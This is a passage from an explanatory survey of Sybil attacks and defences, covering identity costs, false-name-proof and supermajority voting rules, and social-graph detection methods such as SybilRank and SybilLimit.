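Even if the rules stay the same, they apply to addresses or devices, not people. Levine and colleagues note that only manual checks can stop an attacker from obtaining several trusted devices, although the cost may be high. Sharing a resource among several accounts lowers the cost of each. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, give a formula for the saving. If a phone number costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account has a further cost c, the cost per account falls from K + c to K/m + c. With a one-dollar number, five accounts and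 ten cents of other costs per account, it falls from $1.10 to $0.30. Using published prices, the team found that estimates based on one number per account overstated an attacker's costs by 1.6 to 4.3 times.

Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through relays, made a change with a similar effect in 2023, when it raised the limit on how many relays can share one address from two to eight. The team calculated that this made it 8% to 72% cheaper for an attacker to run a quarter of the servers that list Tor's hidden websites, depending on how expensive an address is compared with a relay.

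### Limiting Sybils instead of preventing them

Douceur's result rules out a guarantee that every accepted identity belongs to a different entity. It could still be useful to guarantee that a group of identities belongs to at least a certain number of different entities, even if nobody knows which identities are fake. In *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, Bazzi and Konjevod call this weaker guarantee group distinctness. Their method uses physical distance, which Douceur's model leaves out.

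Timing replies can show that some identities run on different machines. A machine can delay its reply and so appear farther away than it is, but even faster hardware cannot make the reply travel faster and appear closer. Nobody can answer early either, because each reply must include a fresh random string sent by the measuring station, or beacon. Suppose two honest beacons are 1,000 kilometres apart, and the only attacker is 300 kilometres from beacon A. The attacker is then at least 700 kilometres from beacon B, so none of the identities it invents can appear to be within 500 kilometres of B. A user who stores a file with ten identities that tested within 500 kilometres of A, and another ten that tested within 500 kilometres of B, has therefore reached at least ten different machines.

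Colluding attackers can do better, because each can answer whichever beacon suits the group. In one version of the method, three honest beacons can limit how far their signals reach, and a recipient can't tell what the limit is. Bazzi and Konjevod show that k colluding machines can then appear in at most k² places inside the triangle formed by the beacons. Five attackers could simulate at most 25 places, so if identities appear in 100 places there, at least 75 of those places belong to honest machines.

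Bazzi and Konjevod replace Douceur's assumptions with others. They conclude that Lemma 4 doesn't hold once distance counts, but the lemma remains true in a model without distances. Their assumptions are demanding. Delays must reflect distance, participants must stay in one place, and enough of the beacons must be honest. Congestion can spoil the measurements, and so can a corrupt machine that relays other people's messages. The beacons themselves have to come from resource tests like Douceur's or, more practically, from a central authority.

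The method also has a problem specific to voting, because it distinguishes places rather than people. Flatmates who share a home network would look like one voter, while somebody who rented servers in 100 cities could look like 100.

*Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) describes Ergo, a system that limits Sybils by making each newcomer solve a computational puzzle. The puzzle's difficulty is one plus the number of recent arrivals. If an attacker adds 100 fakes in quick succession, the puzzles take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units of work, while an honest newcomer who arrives just afterwards does 101. Whenever arrivals and departures exceed an eleventh of the membership, everyone has to solve an easy puzzle at the same time, and Ergo removes those who fail. Testing everyone at once addresses the problem in Lemma 2, that an attacker can reuse the same resources to validate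 one fake after another. If the attacker has at most 1/18 of the system's resources, Ergo keeps Sybils below one-sixth of all identities, with only a tiny probability of failure.

But Lemma 1 still applies, because the guarantee depends on limiting the attacker's share of the resources. If 10,000 honest participants have one core each, an attacker needs about 590 cores to hold 1/18 of the total. One graphics card can do the work of 3,500 cores on hash puzzles.

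Maleki and colleagues therefore use a different kind of puzzle, a verifiable delay function. Each step of this long calculation depends on the result of the one before, so using more processors doesn't finish it sooner. In every period, each identity has to complete the calculation before a common deadline. The starting value depends on the identity's key and a newly published random number, so nobody can do the work in advance or use one result for two identities. The team estimates that the fastest processor is only two to eight times as fast as an honest participant's, and that a specialised chip might be 28 times as fast. This is much closer to Douceur's condition of nearly equal resources. In the team's tests, one core kept exactly one identity active in each two-second period, compared with about 80,000 when only a signature was required.

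An attacker can still buy or rent more processors. If each core is seven times as fast as an honest participant's machine, someone with 1,000 cores would hold 41% of the active identities alongside 10,000 honest participants. A million identities would need about 143,000 cores running at the same moment, although the minimum cost in processor time is less than a cent per identity per month. Honest participants also have to repeat the work in every period, whether or not there is an attack. The team hasn't measured how well phones would cope. (Bitcoin demands continuing work too, but it gives influence to the work and doesn't count identities.)

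How useful such limits are depends on what the system does. A storage network that keeps many copies of each file can probably tolerate having one fake member in six, but Levine and colleagues note that two identities are enough for an attack on anonymity in Tor. In an election, whether the limit is enough depends on the margin. With 1,000 honest voters, a limit of just under one-sixth allows as many as 199 Sybils. If all of them voted with the minority, an honest majority of 600 to 400 would still win, 600 to 599, but a majority of 590 to 410 would lose.

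## Can a voting rule make extra votes useless?

Even a firm cap on Sybils can leave a close vote open to fraud, as it did with the majority of 590 to 410. Another approach is to count votes in a way that makes the extra ones useless, instead of trying to find them. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by casting extra votes under other names, however everyone else votes. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) combines this with a second condition, participation, which means that nobody ever does better by not voting.

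Majority rule meets the participation condition but isn't false-name-proof. In the club that voted 60 to 40, a member of the minority gained by casting 21 extra votes.

Conitzer found every rule that satisfies both conditions and is also neutral, meaning that it treats all the options alike. Each voter ranks the options, and the rule may use chance. These rules all have the same form. With a fixed probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, the rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and uses only the voters' rankings of those two. If there is at least one vote and every vote ranks the same one higher, that option wins. If the votes differ, a fair coin decides between the two.

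With only two options, A and B, the best rule that makes extra votes useless is to elect an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise to flip a coin. If 100 people vote for A and one votes for B, each option has a 50% chance of winning.

No neutral rule can do better. Let P(a, b) be the chance that A wins with a votes against b. Participation means that one more vote for A cannot lower this chance, because the person who cast it would then have done better by not voting. Once A has a vote, false-name-proofness means that another cannot raise the chance either, because the person who cast the first would gain by adding the second. So P(100, 1) = P(99, 1) = … = P(1, 1), which is one half by neutrality. The rule cannot distinguish 100 supporters from one supporter with 100 accounts, so it has to give both the same even odds against one opponent.

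Because the rule draws a pair of candidates at random, adding more candidates makes it less likely that a candidate everyone ranks first will win. With ten candidates, that favourite is in the pair only one time in five, so it usually loses.

### Charging for extra votes

Conitzer's theorem assumes that extra votes are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) assumes instead that each person's first vote is free and each further vote costs c, perhaps because it takes a new email account and a CAPTCHA. The paper measures c on a scale where a voter's preferred result is worth 1 and the other result is worth 0.

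An extra vote can now make some difference without being worth casting, provided that it raises its side's chance by no more than c. Starting from a tie, where each side has a chance of one half, the rule can therefore add c for every vote in the leader's margin. As long as both sides have at least one vote, the leader wins with probability

min{1, 1/2 + c × margin}

and a side that has all the votes wins outright. Wagman and Conitzer proved that no other neutral rule meeting both conditions gives the leader a better chance at any count.

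If c = 0.15 and the vote is 3 to 1, the margin is two, so the leader wins with probability 0.5 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.8. A supporter who added a fourth vote would raise that probability to 0.95, but the gain of 0.15 would only cover the cost of casting it. If c is at least 0.5, a lead of one vote is enough to win with certainty, so the rule is the same as majority rule.

The rule uses a lottery only when the margin is below 1/(2c). *Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions* (Wagman, 2009) gives the full proof that such close results become rare as the electorate grows, so the probability of electing the majority's choice approaches 1. If c is 0.1, for example, a margin of five votes or more avoids the lottery. When each voter is equally likely to favour either side, the margin falls below five about 4% of the time with 10,000 voters and about 0.4% of the time with a million.

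This result assumes that each cheat pays alone. Suppose four voters are tied at 2 to 2, with c again 0.15. If the two supporters of A agree to cast one extra vote each, A's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so each of them pays 0.15 and gains 0.3. To remove this incentive, the rule has to limit the effect of an extra vote to c divided by the number of people who could share its cost. The leader's chance then becomes 1/2 plus the sum of c/k, where k runs from the loser's votes up to one less than the winner's. At 3 to 1, this is 0.5 + 0.15/1 + 0.15/2 = 0.725.

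The difference from 0.8 grows with the electorate, because a larger group of supporters can split the cost among more people. In a large vote the sum is close to c times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so the ratio matters but the number of votes in the margin does not. With c = 0.15, a lead of 60 to 40 gives the leader a 56% chance of winning, and so does 600,000 to 400,000. To be certain of winning, the leader would need about 28 times as many votes as the other side. Wagman and Conitzer calculated that in very large electorates, with c = 0.1 and each side having between one third and two thirds of the support, the rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time.

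The supporters have to trust one another to pay, which is hard for a million strangers, but a few companies can do it. The broadband industry, for example, jointly paid for its campaign of comments to the FCC.

### What c is worth in money

Even against a lone cheat, the leader needs a large margin to be sure of winning when c is small. Suppose that an account costs $0.10 and the result is worth $10,000 to the cheat. Then c is 0.10/10,000 = 0.00001, and the leader is certain to win only with a margin of 50,000 votes. A lead of 6,000 to 4,000 gives the leader a 52% chance. If voters split 60 to 40, the majority is certain to win only when there are at least 250,000 voters. If each voter is equally likely to choose either side, a typical margin reaches 50,000 only with about 2.5 billion voters. Few electorates are large enough to benefit from the theorem about large electorates.

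The rule works only if every voter's cost is at least c, so the organiser can't base c on a typical voter. One person with unusually cheap accounts, or an unusually large stake, forces the organiser to discount everybody's votes.

A further problem is that when accounts get cheaper in bulk, the same lead counts for less as the number of votes grows. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extends the rule to costs that change with the number of accounts. If each account costs less than the one before, and the leader isn't already certain to win, the leader's chance of winning is 1/2 plus the cost of going from as many accounts as the loser has votes to as many as the leader has. Suppose the first account is free, the second costs 0.10, the third 0.05 and the fourth 0.03. A lead of 2 to 1 then gives a 60% chance, but a lead of 4 to 3 gives only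 53%. Accounts that share a phone number get cheaper in a similar way.

An organiser might try to raise c by making registration harder for everyone, but then the first vote takes more effort too. A voter whose ballot is unlikely to matter may do better by not voting, so the participation condition fails. Wagman and Conitzer suggest compensating voters with something that is useless to a person who already has one, such as a coupon.

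For three options, the two researchers found the best rule only under extra assumptions: every option gets at least one vote, and voters care only whether their favourite wins. This rule has some odd effects. With c = 0.3 and votes of 4, 2 and 1, the second-place option has no chance of winning, but one more vote for the last-place option gives the second-place option a chance of 1 in 30. They found no general formula for four or more options, though a computer can work out the best rule for a given case.

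### Narrowing the choice

Other researchers have asked whether useful rules exist when extra votes are free but the question is simpler or the condition is weaker. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study rules that don't use chance. They require only that nobody gain by repeating their own ballot; the condition doesn't cover adding different ones. Even this weaker condition, together with participation, means that a repeated ballot never changes the result and that the rule ignores who cast which ballot.

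So no such rule can be neutral. Suppose one person votes for A and another for B, and the rule picks A. If the two voters swap ballots, the rule must still pick A, because it ignores who cast which ballot. But swapping the ballots has the same effect as swapping the names of the options, so a neutral rule would have to pick B.

More is possible when the options lie on a line and each voter prefers results closer to their own ideal. Suppose a club is voting on its annual fee, now $50. Choosing the middle vote is not false-name-proof, because a member who wants a high fee can raise the middle vote by casting extra votes. In 2011, Todo and colleagues, whose work Bonifacio and Fioravanti summarise, identified all the rules that are false-name-proof here, treat voters alike and never pick a fee when another would suit someone better and nobody worse. Each of these rules has a default value, which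 stands if there are votes on both sides of it. If every vote is above the default, the lowest vote wins, and if every vote is below it, the highest wins. With $50 as the default, votes of $60, $70 and $80 raise the fee to $60, and repeating the $80 vote a thousand times changes nothing. Adding a single vote for $40 would keep the fee at $50.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti also studied elections in which voters choose any number of items from a list, such as books for a library. If a voter's wish for one book can depend on which others the library buys, no rule can satisfy both conditions while also making every selection possible, treating the books alike and depending only on each voter's favourite selection. A rule can meet all five requirements if preferences are separable, meaning that a voter who wants a book wants it whatever else the library buys. Allowing even one preference that isn't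 separable makes this impossible again.

The rules that work for separable preferences have the library buy either every book that at least one person votes for or only the books that everyone votes for. Extra votes are useless because one vote already has all the power it could have. These rules may suit a small group of friends, but in an open poll any stranger could impose a book under the first rule or veto one under the second.

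### Protecting the status quo

The rule for the club fee favours one value over the others, which a neutral rule could not do. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) also favours the status quo, but it aims to limit what Sybils can do rather than to make extra votes useless. It assumes that Sybils make up at most a known share σ of the voters. The rule should be safe, meaning that Sybils cannot bring about a change that most honest voters oppose. It should also be live, meaning that if enough honest voters agree on a change, they can bring it about whatever the Sybils do.

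Suppose that everyone votes on a single proposal. The worst case for safety is that all the Sybils vote for it. They then supply a share σ of the votes, and the honest voters make up the remaining 1 − σ. The proposal has an honest majority only if more than half of them, a share of (1 − σ)/2, support it too. It should therefore pass only with more than

σ + (1 − σ)/2 = (1 + σ)/2

of all the votes. A lower threshold would let the Sybils win with slightly less than half of the honest voters.

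The worst case for liveness is that all the Sybils vote against the proposal. Even if every honest voter supports it, it then gets only 1 − σ of the votes. This exceeds (1 + σ)/2 only if σ is less than one third.

With σ = 0.2 and 1,000 votes, there are 200 Sybils and 800 honest voters, and the proposal needs more than 600 votes. If all the Sybils support it, it still needs 401 honest votes, which is a majority of 800. If they all oppose it, it needs 601 honest votes, or just over 75%. That requirement rises quickly as σ approaches one third:

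| Share of Sybils (σ) | Votes needed for change | Honest support needed if every Sybil opposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 50% | over 50% |
| 5% | over 52.5% | over 55.3% |
| 10% | over 55% | over 61.1% |
| 20% | over 60% | over 75% |
| 30% | over 65% | over 92.9% |
| One third | over 66.7% | impossible |

If Sybils hold one third or more of the votes, they can veto any change, but they can't force one through as long as the organiser keeps raising the threshold to match σ.

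The rule is not false-name-proof, because a campaigner who is one vote short still gains by inventing another voter. Its guarantee holds only while the Sybils stay within the share that the organiser allowed for, and it protects only the status quo. In the club that voted 60 to 40, the attacker added 21 no votes to the 100 honest ones, so σ was about 17% and a change needed more than 71 of the 121 votes. If a no vote meant change, the 61 no votes would have failed and the status quo would have survived. But if a yes vote meant change, the 60 honest yes votes would have failed too, so the attacker could have blocked the change without winning a majority.

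Shahaf and colleagues extended the idea to votes on several proposals. To win, a proposal must beat the status quo by the required supermajority. It must also beat, by the same supermajority, every other proposal that beats the status quo in this way. If no proposal meets both conditions, the status quo remains.

For a number such as the club fee, their rule treats the most extreme votes for change as Sybil votes. Suppose the fee is $50, σ is 0.2, and the votes are $55, $60, $65, $70 and $500. The middle vote is above $50, so the rule removes the highest fifth of the votes, which is the $500 vote. The two middle votes are now $60 and $65, and the rule selects the one closer to the current fee, so the fee rises to $60. The false-name-proof rule would have raised it only to $55. Knowing a limit on σ therefore allows a larger change, and one honest member can no longer veto it.

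### When honest voters stay at home

These calculations assume that every honest person votes. Real people often don't, while a Sybil's owner can make sure that it always does. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) proposes adding imaginary votes for the status quo before counting. With full turnout, this is equivalent to the supermajority rule. If σ is 0.2, the organiser adds 200 imaginary votes to the 1,000 cast, and a proposal again needs more than 600 votes to win.

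If some honest people don't vote, the organiser has to decide what to assume about their views. The cautious assumption is that all these absentees oppose the change. Let μ be their share of all the identities, Sybils included. The proposal still needs votes from more than (1 + σ)/2 of all the identities, but it can get at most 1 − σ − μ if the Sybils oppose it. Safety and liveness are therefore compatible only if 3σ + 2μ < 1. Meir and colleagues proved that no other rule can do better under this assumption. If 20% of the identities are Sybils, fewer than 20% can belong to absentees. Even with no Sybils, more than half of the honest people must vote.

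Real turnout is often much lower. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people, or about 4,800, took part. No rule could have guaranteed that a proposal had majority support among everyone eligible, because the roughly 59,200 people who did not vote might all have opposed it.

If the absentees hold the same mix of views as the people who vote, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1, which means that Sybils must cast less than a third of the votes. The Cambridge vote could then have tolerated almost 2,400 of them. But the assumption is optimistic, because people who vote on a budget are probably those who most want something from it, and their views may differ from those of the absentees.

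Meir and colleagues also consider letting absentees delegate their votes to the active voter whose views are closest to theirs. On a yes-or-no question, this has the same effect as everyone voting, so the original limit of one third applies again. Someone would still have to persuade absentees to choose a delegate, and a Sybil could present itself as one.

### Is it fair to favour the status quo?

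Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that the status quo deserves a special place in any vote, even one without Sybils. If a government asks residents where to move a hospital and lists only new sites, it has already decided that the hospital will move. Shapiro and Talmon would require the ballot to include the option of leaving it where it is. For a new hospital, they would include the option of not building one.

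This is a good reason to always put the status quo on the ballot, but a weaker reason to count 200 imaginary votes in its favour. The harm from that protection falls entirely on people who suffer under the present arrangement, and with σ = 0.2, a reform that 70% of honest voters want can fail. Once a bad decision passes, it becomes the status quo, and the same threshold protects it from repeal.

Some votes have no acceptable default. An election to fill an empty seat could leave the seat empty, and a budget may run out on a fixed date whether or not voters agree on the next one. A site like Digg has to rank thousands of new links every day and has no existing order to protect. The method works best where doing nothing is possible and a delay does little harm, such as when a club votes on changing its constitution.

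### Estimating the share of Sybils

The organiser has to choose σ before counting the votes, and may set it too low or too high. Suppose the organiser allows for 10% Sybils and sets the threshold at 55%, but the true share is 20%. Out of 1,000 votes, a proposal needs 551. If all 200 Sybils vote for it, it passes with only 351 of the 800 honest votes, or 44%. Setting σ too high prevents this, but can block changes that honest voters want.

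Shahaf and colleagues suggest picking voters at random and checking whether each one is genuine, perhaps by looking at their Facebook profiles. If 20 out of 200 are fake, the estimated share of fake voters is 10%, and the organiser can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 14%. Using 14% as σ gives a threshold of 57%.

That margin covers only random sampling error. If the checkers recognise just half of the fakes, the true share is probably nearer 20%, and a larger sample will only make them more confident of the wrong figure. An attacker can also invent a profile. The checks on the sample therefore have to be much better than those used to admit voters, though the organiser can spend far more time per person when checking 200 people than when checking everyone.

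An attacker can also add more Sybils after the check, so the organiser should close the roll before drawing the sample. Where registration is open and free, σ can be almost any size. At the FCC, about four fifths of the comments were fake. On Moltbook, about 99% of the agents were extra if each owner is counted once. A supermajority rule could have stopped either group from forcing a change, but nothing could have passed without that group's consent.

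The rule therefore needs some other method to keep σ well below a third. If a system like Ergo, which uses computational puzzles, kept Sybils below a sixth of all identities, a threshold of 58.3% would be safe at full turnout. Honest voters could then pass any proposal that more than 70% of them supported, even if every Sybil voted against it.

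## Can social connections reveal invented voters?

A supermajority rule can only work while Sybils hold less than a third of the votes, so something else has to keep most of them off the roll. One proposal is to detect them by their friendships. An attacker can create any number of accounts and connect them to one another, but can link them to a real person only if that person agrees. Invented accounts should form a cluster with few ties to anyone else, so a computer might find them even if every profile looks genuine.

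Researchers treat a social network as a graph, in which each account is a node and each friendship is an edge between two nodes. Real people's accounts make up the honest region, and the attacker's accounts make up the Sybil region. An attack edge is a friendship between accounts in different regions. The attacker can create any edges inside the Sybil region but needs a real person's consent for each attack edge.

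### A graph of twelve accounts

Ann, Ben, Cat, Dan, Eve and Fay are all friends with one another, which makes 15 friendships. An attacker creates six Sybils that are also all friends with one another, which makes another 15. Then Fay accepts a friend request from one of the Sybils. The graph now has 12 nodes and 31 edges, one of which is an attack edge.

Conductance measures how well a group connects to the rest of the graph. It is the number of edges leaving the group, divided by the total of its members' friend counts. One edge leaves the group of Sybils, and their friend counts add up to 31, so their conductance is 1/31, or about 0.03. For the group of Ann, Ben and Cat, nine edges leave and the friend counts add up to 15, so the conductance is 0.6. The conductance of a whole graph is the lowest conductance of any group with at most half of the total friend count. In this graph, that is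 the Sybils' 1/31.

A random walk starts at one account and keeps moving to a randomly chosen friend. After three steps, a walk that starts at Ann has a 15% to 17% chance of being at each of the six people and a 5% chance of being anywhere among the Sybils. The mixing time is the number of steps after which a walk's position hardly depends on where it began. It is about three steps among the six people alone but dozens for the whole graph, because a walk among the people has only about one chance in 31 of crossing the attack edge at each step. A network is fast-mixing if its mixing time grows only with the logarithm of its size, so going from a thousand members to a million only doubles it.

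SybilRank uses short walks to rank accounts for the operator of a social network. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) describes the walks as starting from accounts that the operator knows to be real. This is equivalent to giving those accounts some trust and letting it spread along friendships for a few steps. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popularity alone doesn't earn a high score. If Ann starts with one unit of trust and it spreads for three steps, the six people score about 0.03 each. The Sybil that befriended Fay scores 0.004, and the other five Sybils score 0.001 each. Adding more Sybils would not help the attacker, because all their trust would still have to come through the one attack edge.

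### Comparing the ends of short walks

SybilRank needs an operator who can see the whole network. SybilGuard (2006) and its successor SybilLimit (2008) let each member check strangers without such an operator. In *SybilLimit*, the member doing the checking is called the "verifier" and the stranger is called the "suspect".

Both methods replace ordinary random walks with random routes. Each member makes a random table that pairs every friendship over which a message can arrive with one over which it must leave. Two messages that arrive over the same friendship therefore follow the same path from then on. SybilLimit works as follows:

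1. The suspect sends a public key to a random friend, who passes it on according to the table. The message travels w steps, where w is the mixing time.
2. The member at the end records the key under the last friendship that the message crossed, which is the route's tail. Each tail has room for one key.
3. The suspect repeats this thousands of times, with new tables in every round, and learns where each route ended. The verifier collects tails in the same way, but doesn't register a key.
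4. The verifier compares the two lists. If a tail is on both, the verifier asks the member who keeps its record whether the suspect's key is there.
5. The verifier counts how many suspects have got in through each of the verifier's own tails, and rejects a suspect who would push a count far above the average.

Honest people pass step 4 for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. Suppose a network has a million friendships, and the verifier and the suspect each pick 1,000 of them at random. Each of the verifier's picks has a 99.9% chance of missing the suspect's whole list. The chance that all 1,000 miss is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the lists have a 63% chance of sharing a friendship. With 2,000 picks each, the chance is 98%. In general, if there are m friendships, each side needs only a few times √m picks. The walks have to be as long as the mixing time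 because shorter walks tend to end near where they started, so the picks would not be random.

A Sybil's message can enter the honest region only over an attack edge. Honest members' tables then determine its route, so all messages that cross the same edge in the same round follow the same path. The attacker controls only how many steps a message has left when it crosses. With ten-step routes, each attack edge therefore gives the attacker at most ten tails per round, however many Sybils there are, and few of those tails are on the verifier's list.

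Some of the verifier's own routes will cross an attack edge, and the attacker can then fake any number of matches at the tails of those routes. Step 5 limits how many Sybils get in this way by capping the count for each tail. Colluders who can satisfy the vouching rule that Douceur analysed can admit any number of invented members, whereas in SybilLimit the limit depends on the number of attack edges.

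### What 10,000 attack edges can buy

SybilGuard uses one long route for each member instead of thousands of short ones, and a verifier accepts a suspect if their routes cross. In a simulated network of a million people, the route had to be 1,906 steps long, and each attack edge could admit up to one Sybil per step. With more than about 15,000 attack edges, over half of the routes entered the Sybil region and the method gave no protection. SybilLimit used ten-step routes in the same network.

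| In a network of n honest members | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Sybils per attack edge grow in proportion to | √n log n | log n |
| Sybils per attack edge with a million members | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack edges needed for Sybils to equal a million members | about 500 | about 100,000 |

A defense that relies only on mixing time cannot improve much on SybilLimit's bound. Yu and colleagues proved that an attacker can attach a small, fixed number of Sybils to each attack edge while the network stays fast-mixing. Such a defense cannot distinguish these Sybils from real people with few friends.

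Even a near-optimal bound allows many false votes. With 10,000 attack edges, an attacker could get about 100,000 Sybils accepted alongside the million honest members. If the honest members split 540,000 to 460,000, the Sybils could raise the minority's total to 560,000, enough to win. The supermajority rule would stop the Sybils from forcing a change, since they make up only one eleventh of the voters, but a change they all opposed would need the support of 60% of honest voters. These figures assume that every honest member votes. At the 7.5% turnout of the Cambridge budget vote, the 100,000 Sybils would outnumber the 75,000 honest voters.

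The bound also applies only to the Sybils that exist at one moment. Liu, Gao and colleagues point out in *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses* (2015) that an attacker can delete Sybils that have voted and register new ones. If a poll checked voters only as they arrived, 100,000 Sybils could vote in the morning and another 100,000 in the afternoon. Closing the roll before the vote prevents this, but the researchers also found that an attacker who keeps replacing Sybils can disable the limits in step 5. SybilLimit can then admit any number of Sybils at once.

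### Hiding a copy of the whole network

SybilLimit's guarantee assumes that attack edges are scarce and that the honest region is fast-mixing. Yu and colleagues tested the second assumption on data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, counting co-authors as friends. They found that routes of 10 to 15 steps were long enough. The most thorough test of both assumptions is in *SoK*, a 2013 paper by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues.

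Researchers first asked which property of a social network is hardest for an attacker to fake. Their simulated attacker copied an entire network to create the Sybil region, the part made up of fake accounts. The attacker then sent as many friend requests as the original network had friendships, mostly to popular members, and the real members accepted either 1% or 10% of them. One of the networks was Facebook's New Orleans community as of 2007, which had 63,392 members and 816,886 friendships.

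| New Orleans network | Before the attack | 1% accepted | 10% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack edges | 0 | 8,119 | 81,434 |
| Longest distance between two members, in steps | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Estimated conductance | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

The clustering coefficient is the share of a member's friends who are also friends with one another, averaged over all members. Like the longest distance, it barely changed. The distribution of friend counts across members is even easier to fake, because a copied network has the same distribution without any attack edges. Only conductance revealed the weaker attack, falling by three quarters. Under the stronger attack, conductance returned to its original value, because the attack edges connected the two halves about as well as the honest network connected its own communities.

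SybilLimit showed the same pattern when Alvisi and colleagues used it to rank accounts from most to least trustworthy. Its precision, the share of honest accounts among those ranked highest, was high when members accepted 1% of the requests and fell quickly as they accepted more.

SybilLimit also excludes many members of the honest region. It needs a fast-mixing network, so its designers first remove every account with fewer than five friends, and repeat until every remaining account has at least five. This removed 36% of the members of the New Orleans network. In Wiki-Talk, a network drawn from Wikipedia's edit history, it removed over 85%, leaving 13,069 of 92,117. SybilLimit in effect treats every removed account as a Sybil. A storage network might manage without members who have few connections, but an election that excluded them would fail the condition of inclusion.

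### What real Sybils did on RenRen

Alvisi and colleagues also looked at how Sybils behaved on two real social networks. On Tuenti, SybilRank found large clusters of fake accounts, arranged in stars, meshes and trees, with few links to real users, as the theory predicts. But some of the remaining accounts were also Sybils, and the researchers who worked with Tuenti could not disclose how many, so the case doesn't show how many SybilRank missed.

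Yang and colleagues found no large clusters among the fake accounts on RenRen, a large Chinese social network. Most fakes had no links to other fakes and many links to real people.

Alvisi and colleagues simulated this behaviour on the New Orleans network and measured how often each method ranked a random honest account above a random Sybil. Random guessing would score 0.5. SybilLimit scored 0.45, SybilGuard 0.44 and three other methods between 0.34 and 0.49. The method that scored 0.34 had been almost perfect on the same network against 10,000 Sybils with 50,000 attack edges, when the Sybils also had many links to one another. So a good simulation result may depend mostly on how the researchers expect attackers to behave.

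The theorem behind SybilLimit assumes that attack edges are scarce. RenRen's fakes broke that assumption, so they don't contradict the theorem. A fake with twenty real friends receives trust from twenty people, just as a real person does. This attack takes more effort per vote, since each Sybil needs its own real friends instead of sharing one attack edge with nine others, but at least some attackers on RenRen managed it.

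Yang's team caught these fakes with a much simpler rule, which flagged any account that had less than half of its friend requests accepted and a clustering coefficient below 0.01. This found over 98% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of real users. An attacker can get around the rule by having the fakes befriend one another. If real people accept one request in ten, a fake account gets nine refusals for each real friend, and needs eight fake friends to raise its acceptance rate to half. Those links make the fakes cluster again, which SybilLimit and SybilRank can detect. Alvisi and colleagues therefore recommend using several defences together. But the combination gets weaker as people become less careful and accept more requests. If they accept three in ten, an account needs only four fake friends for every three real ones.

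### Real communities that look invented

Suppose the second six accounts in the graph of twelve belong to real people in another village, one of whom once worked with Fay. The edges are the same as when those accounts were Sybils, so the conductance, the random walks and the SybilRank scores are the same too. A method that uses only the graph must give the same result in both cases, so it cannot admit the villagers and reject the Sybils. The two clubs with matching ballot boxes had the same problem, and information about friendships does not remove it.

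Alvisi and colleagues describe real social networks as collections of close communities with fairly loose ties between them. Two honest communities can be as weakly connected to each other as either is to the Sybils. In an election, detection errors would therefore fall unevenly, and a remote town or a minority that mostly keeps to itself could lose its votes as a group.

Alvisi and colleagues propose that each user whitelist a local community, listing nearby accounts the user can trust, instead of trying to classify the whole network. Their recommended method uses random walks that have a small chance of jumping back to the user at every step, so they mostly visit accounts nearby. It ranks accounts by how often the walks visit them, divided by their number of friends. If the user's community is fast-mixing and has few links to the outside, a list as long as the community will consist almost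 entirely of its members. They proved this for almost every starting point in such a community. In their simulations, the method worked about as well when members accepted 5% of the attacker's requests as SybilLimit did at 1%, and it didn't require removing anyone from the network first.

How well social connections reveal Sybils depends heavily on the method used. One older method builds a community by repeatedly adding whichever neighbour keeps the group's conductance lowest. Alvisi and colleagues found that an attacker can defeat it with two attack edges by arranging the Sybils in a chain, each linked to the two before it and the two after it. Once the method enters the chain, it adds every Sybil.

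### Why local lists don't make a roll

A whitelist, like PGP's web of trust, works well when each user can choose different people to rely on, for example to store copies of a file, but an election needs one roll for everybody. Suppose each of the twelve accounts submits a whitelist. Ann and her friends list one another, and so do the other six, whether they are villagers or Sybils. A roll of everyone on any list would include all the Sybils, and a roll of only those on every list would be empty. Admitting the accounts on the most lists would amount to a vote on the roll, in which the attacker could cast one vote for each Sybil. SybilLimit has a similar difficulty, because each verifier decides separately and two honest verifiers can disagree about the same suspect. A small share of verifiers, usually those close to attack edges, have no proven protection.

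The theorem that applied to the copied PGP keys also explains why the lists are so hard to combine fairly. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. The computer scientist Traupman describes a function as symmetric if relabelling the nodes doesn't change their scores. A function is Sybil-proof if nobody can do better by inventing accounts.

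In the graph of twelve accounts, if Fay swaps places with the Sybil that befriended her, and each of the other five friends swaps with one of the other Sybils, the connections stay the same. A symmetric function must therefore give each Sybil the same score as the person it swapped with.

Asymmetric functions can be Sybil-proof under certain conditions. In one kind, trust flows outward from a chosen member and each friendship can carry only a limited amount, so all the Sybils behind one attack edge share what that edge can carry. (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, proposed stronger conditions for networks whose members do work for one another.) But somebody has to choose the starting member. SybilRank scored the six friends higher because it started from Ann, and starting from a Sybil would have reversed the scores. If the starting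 member were drawn by lot, the chance of picking a Sybil would be one half, or more if the attacker made more Sybils.

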